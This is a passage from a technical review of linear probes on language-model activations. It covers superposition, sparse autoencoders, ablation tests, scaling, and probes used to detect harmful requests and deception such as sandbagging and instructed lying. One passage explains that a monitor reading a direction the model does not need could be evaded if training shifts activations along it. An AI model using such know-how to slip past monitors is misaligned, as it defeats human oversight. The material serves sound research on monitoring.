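With a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, a typical input can have 37 active concepts before false alarms become common. With 37 active, the million probes together would produce about one false alarm in every 14 inputs. The random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees correct answers on every input only when at most four concepts are active.

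Someone who knew the concept vectors could find inputs that cause false positives. Among a million random vectors, the 100 that most increase a given probe's reading would together raise it to about 6, even though the probe's concept is absent. Eight well-chosen concepts would be enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. Ordinary text can also differ from the average case, since related concepts tend to occur together and may have overlapping vectors. False positives are also more common for weakly represented concepts. If a concept adds only 0.5 to the reading and we halve the threshold to match, the false-positive rate rises from 0.07% to about 5%.

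### Why a straight boundary can bend

Superposition can also make a probe fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose we train a probe to detect when the amount of red is above one half, using only mixtures of red with green and of green with blue. The probe $(1, 1/\sqrt3)$ responds with 1 to red, 0 to green and −1 to blue, so its score is $z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}}$. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every training mixture correctly. But in mixtures of red and blue, the blue lowers the score. If the two amounts are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which red is above one half, and its accuracy is 62.5%.

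Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain this failure geometrically. In the three-dimensional space of colour amounts, the points where red equals one half form a flat plane. Compressing this space to two dimensions folds the plane. The boundary in the activations runs parallel to the green vector for mixtures with green, and parallel to the blue vector for mixtures with blue. The two parts meet at $(1/2, 0)$ in a 60-degree bend. A straight boundary that matches one part must be wrong on the other.

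The probe's mistake looks like relying on a correlated feature, because red and blue never appeared together in training. Adding mixtures of the two to the training data would expose the problem, but no linear probe could then fit all the data.

### A test on unseen combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The task was again to detect when the target concept's value was above 0.5. Whenever the target was active in training, all the other active concepts came from one half of the concept list. In the test data, they came from the other half.

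One method they tested was sparse coding. It takes a dictionary $A$, a matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, and finds the concept values for each activation separately by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert h - Az\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term measures how well the values reproduce the activation, and the second favours solutions with few active concepts. With the true dictionary, this method was about 97% accurate on the unseen combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained the information needed to generalise, even where linear probes failed.

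A researcher studying a real model doesn't have the true dictionary and must learn one from activations, often by training a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder tries to reconstruct the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each active latent. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. The encoder computes the latents in a single pass, whereas sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation.

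Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a linear probe with sparse autoencoders and classical dictionary learning, which alternates between sparse coding and improving the dictionary. With up to 500 concepts, classical dictionary learning reached 92% accuracy on unseen combinations, compared with 83% for the probe. With many more concepts, it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

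The main problem was the learned dictionary. With 5,000 concepts, the vectors learned by sparse autoencoders and by classical dictionary learning had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true vectors. Replacing an autoencoder's encoder with sparse coding, while keeping its dictionary, barely improved the recovered concept values.

Some of this failure may come from a shortage of data. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so with 10,000 concepts, each one appeared about five times on average. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, the average correlation between the recovered and true values rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000 examples, where each concept appeared about 100 times. Most of the sparse autoencoders improved little with more data, and one type got worse.

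The simulations were also difficult for linear probes by design. The experiment with 100 concepts used only 47 dimensions, close to the smallest number at which sparse coding works. If we read the target concept along its own vector, interference from other concepts has a standard deviation of about 0.25, almost as large as the natural variation in the concept's value. In this experiment, a linear probe reached 68% accuracy on unseen combinations, and classical dictionary learning reached 88%. A language model with 4,096 dimensions may have much less interference, but nobody knows how many concepts it stores or how many are active at once.

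### Results on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the methods on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using eight text-classification datasets. They trained a logistic probe on the raw activations, on the latents of a sparse autoencoder, or on the concept values from classical dictionary learning. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary learning |
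|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Classical dictionary learning did best on both models, but it beat the raw activations by only 0.17 percentage points. On Pythia-70M, this is about as large as the probe's variation between training runs. The test data also resembled the training data, so the results don't show whether sparse coding would help on unseen combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

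The high accuracy of the plain probes suggests that superposition does little to stop them from detecting these particular concepts on familiar data. These concepts, which include people's professions, the topics of news articles and the sentiment of reviews, are broad and common in text. Rare concepts could be much harder to read, and average accuracy on such datasets wouldn't reveal a problem like the one with false alarms.

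### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

A much larger comparison also found little benefit from sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no datasets and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic probe on them. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

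Researchers tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the available probing methods would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoder probes also didn't help on average when labels were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. When the labels contained random errors, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression. Overall, autoencoder probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

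Earlier work reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that combined latents from all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time against methods that read only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the competing methods could also use all tokens.

Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on out-of-distribution data too. In one task, the probe detected the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The autoencoder had learned a latent for the English words rather than for the concept in both languages.

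Latents can still help researchers understand what a probe uses. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent responded mainly to punctuation, which led Kantamneni and colleagues to discover that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. But they could have found the same correlation with logistic regression, which also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.

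Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that such results reflect poor dictionaries and aren't evidence against superposition. Their simulations support this, since sparse coding worked well with the true dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues raise another possibility, that even a model's true concepts would give a probe only a mild advantage. Their datasets can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true dictionary of Gemma 2 9B.

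Standard evaluations of sparse autoencoders may not show whether a dictionary is good. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose vectors had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several of these tests.

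## Is the direction a probe finds the one the model uses?

A probe can detect a concept almost perfectly along a direction that the model's later layers don't use. To learn whether the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. In one experiment, deleting the directions that best revealed calendar dates hardly affected a model's ability to count the days between them. The angle between those directions and the ones that did matter seemed to confirm this result, but chance would produce the same angle. The directions that did matter were also found by searching for those that would damage the model's performance most.

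### Why reading and use can differ

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation gives a date exactly, the second gives the same date with some noise, and later layers use only the second. With enough data, the best linear probe puts all its weight on the first coordinate. The probe predicts every date correctly, but erasing that coordinate would not change the model's behavior.

More generally, the weights of a least-squares probe depend only on how the activations vary with one another and with the label. Behaviour depends on the gradient $g$, a vector whose entries give the change in the output $f$ when we raise each coordinate slightly. If we delete the part of an activation $h$ that lies along a unit vector $u$, the output changes by about

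$$f(h) - f\big(h - (u\cdot h)\,u\big) \approx (u\cdot h)(u\cdot g).$$

Fitting the probe never involves $g$. But training adjusts later layers to use what earlier layers compute, which is one reason to expect at least some alignment between the two directions. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) conclude in *When and How Long?* that the directions will generally differ, because deep networks have no structural reason to align them, but this is too strong as a general claim. The degree of alignment in a given model has to be measured.

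### The ablation test

To test whether a model uses a subspace, researchers project it out of every activation at one layer, as in concept removal, and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. They repeat this with random subspaces of the same dimension, since removing any subspace may lower its accuracy somewhat.

If deleting a subspace doesn't reduce accuracy, the model may still use it. For example, later layers might average ten copies of a date, so deleting one would make little difference. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, can also mislead. Later layers may respond strongly to a change along a direction in which ordinary activations never vary, so steering can change the output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction.

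### Counting days

Fadnavis and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 2 2B with 3,650 prompts, ten wordings for each day of the year. The probe predicted the sine and cosine of the date's position in the year, so that 31 December and 1 January had similar values. Its $R^2$ reached 0.996 at the best layer and was 0.981 at layer 1, where they ran the main ablation test.

They then asked the model 332 questions such as how many days there are between 15 March and 22 June, and it answered about 42% correctly. Deleting the probe's subspace at layer 1 lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Deleting random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.94, so the drop from deleting the probe's subspace was within the normal variation for random ones.

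For comparison, they looked for a subspace that the model does need, using a variant of Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). The original method swaps parts of activations between inputs to find a subspace where the swap changes the output in a predicted way. Here, an optimiser instead adjusted four directions so that deleting them made the correct answer as unlikely as possible. They fitted the directions on 232 of the questions. Deleting those directions reduced accuracy on the other 100 questions from 42% to zero.

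The search also worked on three other models:

| Model | Accuracy before | After deleting the DAS subspace | After deleting a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

Fadnavis and colleagues say that the gap between reading and use widens with model size. Their evidence is the ratio of the loss from the DAS subspace to the loss from random subspaces, which rises from 220 in the smallest model to more than 450,000 in the largest. But the random losses are so close to zero that the ratio means little. For Gemma 2 2B, its 95% confidence region includes large negative values. The difference between the two losses is 42 to 51 points, with no clear trend. Neither measure includes the probe, so neither can show that larger models use the probe's directions less.

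The probe reads a single date, whereas the answer to each question depends on the difference between two dates. The researchers tried other targets, including the month, the season and the day of the week, but not the duration. A duration probe at a later layer might find directions that matter more to the answer.

They repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B with single-digit addition and with movement along a number line. Deleting the DAS subspace lowered accuracy from 100% to 32% on addition and from 20% to 0% on the number line. Deleting the probe's subspace had no effect on addition and raised accuracy on the number line by six percentage points. Both probes had an $R^2$ of 1.0, but with only 25 addition prompts and 60 number-line prompts in 2,304 dimensions, a perfect score would be informative only on held-out data.

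### Why 88 degrees is what chance gives

The probe's subspace was about 88 degrees from the DAS subspace. Almost any two small subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this angle is not strong evidence that the two are unrelated.

Let $u_1, \dots, u_p$ and $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces, with $p \le m$. The first principal angle between the subspaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to $p$ angles. Their cosines satisfy

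$$\sum_{i=1}^p \cos^2\theta_i = \sum_{i=1}^p\sum_{j=1}^m (u_i\cdot v_j)^2.$$

For random subspaces, each term on the right has the same average as the squared cosine between two random directions, $1/d$. There are $pm$ terms, so the sum averages $pm/d$ and each squared cosine averages $m/d$. A typical angle is therefore about

$$\arccos\sqrt{m/d}.$$

| Dimension of the DAS subspace | Chance angle for $d$ = 2,304 | Measured angle to the probe |
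|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.3° | 88.3° |
| 4 | 87.6° | 87.9° |
| 6 | 87.1° | 86.7° |

Fadnavis and colleagues often give the chance angle as 88.3°, even for their main four-dimensional results, but that figure belongs to two-dimensional subspaces. For four dimensions, the formula gives 87.6°. (It uses the root mean square of the cosines, and the average of the angles themselves is slightly higher. Random four-dimensional subspaces in one of their simulations averaged 88.0°.)

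The error is small, but it affects one of the paper's conclusions. Repeated resampling of the data gave a 95% confidence interval of 87.28° to 88.28° for the angle between the probe and the four-dimensional DAS subspace. Because its chance value of 88.3° falls just outside this interval, the paper reports a statistically significant deviation from chance and suggests that the two subspaces share a little structure. The interval includes both 87.6° and 88.0°, so the angle is not significantly different from chance.

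A measured angle is informative when it is well below the chance level. We would expect an angle at the chance level from two subspaces with nothing in common, and a probe for any unrelated property would give a similar one. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the ICLR 2025 conference, raises a similar objection to research on how language models arrange categories and hierarchies of concepts. It argues that the reported orthogonality is "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and also appears in settings where it shouldn't. It criticizes findings that concepts form polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and corners, on the same grounds. For example, any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, whatever they represent.

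The chance level also depends on which directions the subspaces could have occupied. The average activations for the 365 dates had an effective dimension of only 11.5. If both subspaces had to lie within the roughly 12 dominant directions, 88 degrees would be remarkably far apart, because two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 12-dimensional space are typically about 55 degrees apart. But the probe's subspace doesn't seem to lie within those directions, since an activation's projection onto it was about 3% as long as the whole activation, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 19% for the DAS subspace.

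### Similar angles, different damage

Fadnavis and colleagues derive an upper bound on the damage from deleting a subspace. The bound shrinks as the subspace overlaps less with the one the model uses. It assumes that activations vary equally in every direction, but these activations do not. Their comparison of methods shows that the angle between the two subspaces is a poor guide to the damage. The subspaces below have four dimensions, but the angle given for the probe is for its original two-dimensional version.

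| Subspace deleted | Angle from the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE, which removes a concept using covariances | 86.8° | −1.0 |
| Leading principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Mean projection, which removes differences between class means | 87.3° | 18.5 |
| Directions of the loss gradient | 85.3° | 5.0 |

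The LEACE subspace and the leading principal components are almost equally far from the DAS subspace, but deleting the LEACE subspace slightly raised accuracy, while deleting the principal components lowered it by 18.5 points. This is probably because the principal components make up much more of the activation, so deleting them changes it more. The comparison with random subspaces has the same problem. They have as many dimensions as the DAS subspace, but deleting the DAS subspace removes a component nearly five times as long. Random changes of equal length would make a fairer comparison.

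Mean projection, which deletes the differences between class means, did almost half as much damage as deleting the subspace that the search had optimised for damage. This also weakens the claim that readable directions don't matter. The ridge probe's weights are a filter, which may lie along directions where activations barely vary, while differences between class means are closer to a pattern.

### What a search for damage finds

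A search for the directions whose deletion does the most damage can find damaging ones even when the model doesn't use the concept. Let the activation be $(z, 0)$, where $z$ encodes a date, and suppose later layers respond only to the second coordinate, so the output doesn't depend on the date. If we delete the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the activation becomes $(z/2, -z/2)$. The second coordinate now depends on the date, and so does the output. A search for damage tends to find such directions because they combine a coordinate that varies a lot with one to which the model is sensitive.

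The size of the damage in Gemma 2 2B suggests that something like this may have happened. Deleting the four directions raised the average loss on the correct answer by about 69 nats, so its probability typically fell by a factor of around $10^{30}$. A model that had lost both dates but retained the range of possible answers could assign equal probability to each whole number from 1 to 365 and have a loss of only 5.9 nats. The deletion therefore did more than remove information about the dates. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned such interventions, and they mention work by Grant and others on interventions that produce activations unlike the model's usual ones.

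Other results support a connection between the DAS subspace and counting days. Deleting the subspace didn't affect accuracy on 80 addition and 80 counting prompts, but it lowered accuracy by ten points on 80 prompts about removing items from a collection. Searches on separate halves of the data found subspaces less than 15 degrees apart. The effect carried over only partly to new wordings, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the larger subspaces that the search found didn't contain the four-dimensional one, and deleting them harmed performance less. There may therefore be more than one subspace whose deletion disrupts the task, and the search returns only one.

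The four directions in Gemma 2 2B also show how the ablation test can miss a direction that matters. Deleting each one separately raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.51 nats, which sums to 1.16 nats, while deleting all four together raised it by 69. Deleting only the weakest reduced accuracy by just 1.4%, so if a probe had found exactly that direction, the test would have made it look almost irrelevant to the model.

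### Reading dates from an untrained network

Fadnavis and colleagues also probed Pythia 1.4B at several stages of training. Before training, the date probe already had an $R^2$ of 0.956, which rose to 0.998 by the end. An index of how closely the activations followed a yearly cycle rose proportionally much more, from 0.002 to 0.063. They conclude that the probe's accuracy reflects the capacity of a wide activation and not what the model has learned. We would expect this if a linear probe can read simple properties from random features.

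Dates make this especially easy. Suppose a probe could only recognise the name of the month and always predicted the middle of that month. If months are equally long, the sine and cosine of the date have an $R^2$ of

$$\left(\frac{\sin(\pi/12)}{\pi/12}\right)^2 \approx 0.977.$$

A probe that has seen examples from every month can do this by memorising twelve words without learning their order. The untrained network scores below this level, and layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B scores barely above it. An $R^2$ near 1 on this task is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the calendar, and whether the model uses what the probe reads is a separate question.

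### Probe directions that change the output

Some probes do find directions that affect behaviour. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to LLaMA-2's activations as it judged statements, which led it to treat false statements as true. Subtracting the direction led it to treat true statements as false. The difference-of-means direction changed the judgements more than the logistic regression direction, even though the two probes generalised about equally well on the larger models. This fits the result for mean projection in Gemma 2 2B, and suggests that when one probe's direction fails an ablation test, another probe's direction may still affect behaviour.

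Even the date probe's direction may be close to one that can influence Gemma 2 2B's output. Fadnavis and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder latent that aligned with the probe and responded to the names of months. When they amplified it strongly, the model filled its answer to a question about elapsed time with month names. This doesn't show that the model uses the latent to count days.

### Detection without causal use

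A probe used only as a detector doesn't have to find a direction that the model uses. A barometer can help predict rain without causing it, and the date probe reads dates well whether or not Gemma 2 uses that direction to count. For detection, the probe's output must stay correlated with the concept on the inputs where the researcher relies on the probe.

Fadnavis and colleagues tried to separate the two readings by changing the activations directly. They moved the part in the DAS subspace towards a date about 180 days away and adjusted a separate part to keep the probe's reading correct. The DAS reading ended up 71 days off, and the probe's only 5.7 days off. They had made the two changes perpendicular, so neither could interfere much with the other. They calculated the 71-day error from the nearest date in DAS coordinates, not from the model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that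 someone with access to the activations can move the two readings separately, but not that a model would learn to do so or that its answers would change by 71 days.

The probe was partly sensitive to the DAS subspace, since deleting that subspace moved the probe's reading by 16.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 for random subspaces. But a monitor that reads a direction that isn't necessary for the model's performance is more likely to fail if developers train the model to avoid setting it off, because training could change the activations along that direction without reducing the model's abilities.

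## Do probes get worse as models get larger?

Probes usually get better as models get larger, at least on test data that resemble the probe's training data. Larger models tend to have wider activations, but they also tend to represent concepts more clearly, which seems to matter more. On new kinds of data, even a probe trained on a very large model can fail almost completely. These failures seem to come mostly from the examples used to train the probe, and there is only weak evidence that the extra dimensions cause them.

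### Accuracy and width

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, trained linear probes on several language models to tell whether a prompt described a positive or negative emotion. They tested the probes on emotions absent from the training set. Probes on models with more than about 2,000 hidden dimensions were clearly more accurate than probes on narrower models.

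These models differed in much more than width. They came from several families, and wider models generally have more layers and parameters and have often had more training. A probe on a wide model may do better simply because the model has learned more about emotions. Width alone doesn't give a probe any new information, as the example of duplicated coordinates shows. To isolate the effect of width, researchers would have to train models that differ only in width, and even then the wider ones would probably learn more.

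*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports results for probes on 25 models and 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14M and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success. But Qwen3-14B has a thousand times as many parameters as Pythia-14M and comes from a different developer, so here too we can't tell how much of the difference is due to width.

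### Different sizes of the same model

Comparing sizes within one family removes some of these differences. Wu and Wei made this comparison using their true and false statements. The statements differ only in the answer, so a probe can't do well just by detecting the topic or style.

With a million labels, the error of their all-layer probe on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion. (Error here is 1 minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5.) The seven models lay close to the curve

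$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86. In the four other families they tested, the factor ranged from 0.76 for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3. Error also fell with size for a linear probe on a single layer, and for the all-layer probe on five other tasks, such as recognising a harmful request inside a jailbreak prompt. Curves fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the error on the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

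Wu and Wei also fitted a formula to their finding that probes need fewer labels on larger models. With $D$ labels, the error on the Qwen2.5 models was roughly

$$E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3{,}400}{3{,}400 + D\sqrt N}.$$

The number of labels needed to get halfway from guessing to the lowest possible error is therefore $3{,}400/\sqrt N$.

Better separation of the two classes doesn't seem to be enough to explain why the larger model needs fewer labels. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion models, $d$ grows from 3,584 to 8,192, and the lowest possible error on the fitted curve falls from 0.096 to 0.058. In the two-cluster model, this means $\|\mu\|^2$ grows by a factor of about 1.45. The number of labels needed for a given angle is proportional to $d/\|\mu\|^2$, so the larger model should need about 1.6 times as many labels. According to Wu and Wei's formula, it needs only about a third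 as many. The mismatch probably arises because the two-cluster model assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. If the larger model's effective dimension grows more slowly than $d$, or if truth lies along directions with more variance, the probe would need very few additional labels to handle the extra coordinates.

Other concepts may not improve so steadily. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover an association supplied in the prompt. Final accuracy was at or barely above the baseline on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but between 0.65 and 0.71 on all sizes from 1 billion up. The jump coincides with a doubling of width from 1,024 to 2,048, close to where Teo and colleagues saw their improvement. But the parameter count also more than doubled, and accuracy improved little beyond 1 billion parameters.

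### Image models

Image encoders show a similar pattern. In Kutluozen and colleagues' tests, a linear probe did better on the middle-sized DINOv3 model than on the smallest, but no better on the largest. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which covers four families of image encoders and 18 datasets, reports that larger models in a family generally reach higher accuracy. Size had no significant effect in any family on the gain from choosing the best internal activations to probe, but with only three or four sizes in each, the test could easily have missed an effect.

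These results may not carry over to image generators, and the experiments on generators described earlier don't isolate width either. Chen and colleagues probed only Stable Diffusion and didn't compare sizes. Ding probed four diffusion models, but two of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α, have quite different architectures. A fair comparison of sizes would need generators of the same design, probed at the same noise level and at comparable positions in the image.

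### Harmful requests from new sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful requests on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were support vector machines trained on the last token's activation in the last layer. The harmful examples came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On held-out examples from the same sources, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate.

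They then ran the same probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly, neither of which was used to train the probes. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests that the probe flagged, then the percentage of harmless requests it flagged.

| Model | Trained on BeaverTailsEval | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.5 / 15.4 | 7.5 / 9.4 |
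| Gemma 3 27B | 16.5 / 20.8 | 0.0 / 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0 / 14.0 | 7.5 / 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 / 14.4 | 0.5 / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.5 / 18.6 | 0.5 / 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.5 / 16.0 | 2.0 / 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.0 / 12.4 | 2.5 / 5.2 |

In nine of the fourteen cases, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because if harmful requests generally scored higher than harmless ones, a probe would flag a larger share of them at any threshold.

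In Wang and colleagues' tests, probes did not reliably improve with model size. For Gemma and Llama, the probe on the larger model caught fewer harmful requests than the probe on the smaller one, with every training set. For Qwen2.5, the probe on the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the one on the 7-billion-parameter model. With so few models, this pattern could be chance, but it differs from the steady improvement that Wu and Wei found.

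Three further tests suggest that the probes had learned the wording of harmful requests. First, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. The probes could therefore have done very well without detecting harm, though this doesn't prove that they relied on words.

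The next, more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and dataset. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The rephrasing changed vocabulary and style as well as sentence structure, so this result doesn't show which pattern the probes were using.

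In a final test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

These tests change the text but keep the model, the probe and the number of dimensions the same, so they are evidence about the training data. They don't show whether a narrower activation would have helped. In training, harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could separate them by style. Wu and Wei's dataset of harmful requests avoids much of this problem by pairing each request with a harmless one that keeps as many of the same words as possible. Error on that dataset did fall as models grew. But the test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, so these probes might also do badly on requests from another source.

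### Choosing which dimensions to keep

If a probe fails because it uses the wrong features, keeping only some of the dimensions might help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained a logistic probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model was honest or deceptive, then tested it on three other kinds of deception. In two, the model had to report on or confirm insider trading. In the third, sandbagging, it deliberately performed badly.

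The probe on the full activation reached an AUROC of 0.706 on insider-trading reports, 0.874 on confirmations and 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained directly on each test scenario, using only the 100 leading principal components of the role-playing data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively, so those components contained enough information to do better.

They then searched for a smaller set of components on which the role-playing probe would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved performance on part of the new data, but always fitted the weights on the role-playing data. They ended up with 8 to 15 components. On data not used in the search, AUROC was 0.929 for insider-trading reports and 0.832 for sandbagging, both more than 0.2 higher than with the full activation.

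Reducing the number of dimensions wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers kept the same number of components but chose those with the most variance, the probe did about as well on confirmations but far worse on the two harder scenarios. Compression can reduce sampling error when labels are scarce, but the leading components can still contain features that accompany deception only in the training scenarios. A probe using the components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred about as badly as one using the full activation.

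The search needs labels from the new scenario, which someone monitoring for an unfamiliar kind of deception wouldn't have. As an alternative, the researchers asked a language model to read the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the difference would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the highest score in two separate runs:

| Test scenario | Full activation | 19 components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with new labels |
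|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge's choice recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. This is promising, but it comes from one layer of one model and one training dataset. The experiment shows that the choice of subspace matters, but it can't show whether the same probe would transfer worse from a wider model, because the model's width never changed.

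### What an auditor gains from more access

An auditor who can read more of a model's layers has more inputs for a probe, which could hurt when labels are scarce. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits, varying the number of layers, the number of queries or labelled examples, and the size of the probe.

The first audit estimated how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity depends only on the classifier's outputs. The second audit tested whether an auditor could detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The prediction alone was no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The raw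 score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Both audits used classifiers whose widest layer had 32 units, so they aren't evidence about high-dimensional activations.

The third audit is more relevant. It used conversations with four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. In some of the conversations, the model had been told to lie about simple facts. The probe, a small neural network, saw the question and the reply but not the instruction to lie. With more access, it also received eight statistics about the probabilities of the reply's tokens, and then the activations of up to six layers, averaged over the reply. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe:

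| What the probe reads | 100 labels | 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus one layer | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus six layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Using one layer with 100 labels gave better results than using no layers with 3,000 labels. With 3,000 labels, making the probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035.

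More access almost never reduced performance on these familiar lies, even with 100 labels. The largest drops for this probe were about 0.003, for example when Goyal and colleagues added the token probabilities for Gemma. But their design made large drops unlikely. They added one layer at a time, froze what the probe had already learned, and started each new stage from the previous predictions, so the probe could largely ignore an unhelpful layer. They also compressed each layer's activation to 256 random directions. A probe that had to learn from every coordinate of six layers at once might do much worse with 100 labels.

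### The same activations with more coordinates

Goyal and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes much closer to isolating the effect of a probe's input dimension. They used 3,000 labels to train one logistic probe on a layer's full activation and another on a compressed version of it. The model, labels and test questions were the same for both probes, which also received the text and token probabilities.

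| Model | Full width $d$ | AUROC with 256 directions | AUROC with full width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 5,120 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| Gemma 27B | 5,376 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

On similar data, the full activation gave a better result every time, even though the probe had more weights than labels. With six full layers, the probe had up to 49,419 weights and still scored at least 0.997 on every model. The worst-case theorems would require far more labels to guarantee a score close to that.

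The compression also lost little useful information. Adding the compressed activations to the text and token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.971. If Mistral's activations varied equally in all 5,120 directions, 256 random directions would preserve only about 5% of the squared distance between the classes, and adding them would have helped little. The improvement suggests that the activations' effective dimension is low.

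### Unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues then tested the neural-network probes on three other kinds of lie: denying knowledge of the answer to a dangerous question, choosing a wrong answer to such a question, and the model misdescribing its own character. Probes given 3,000 labels and access to all six layers had an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies but 0.67 on these.

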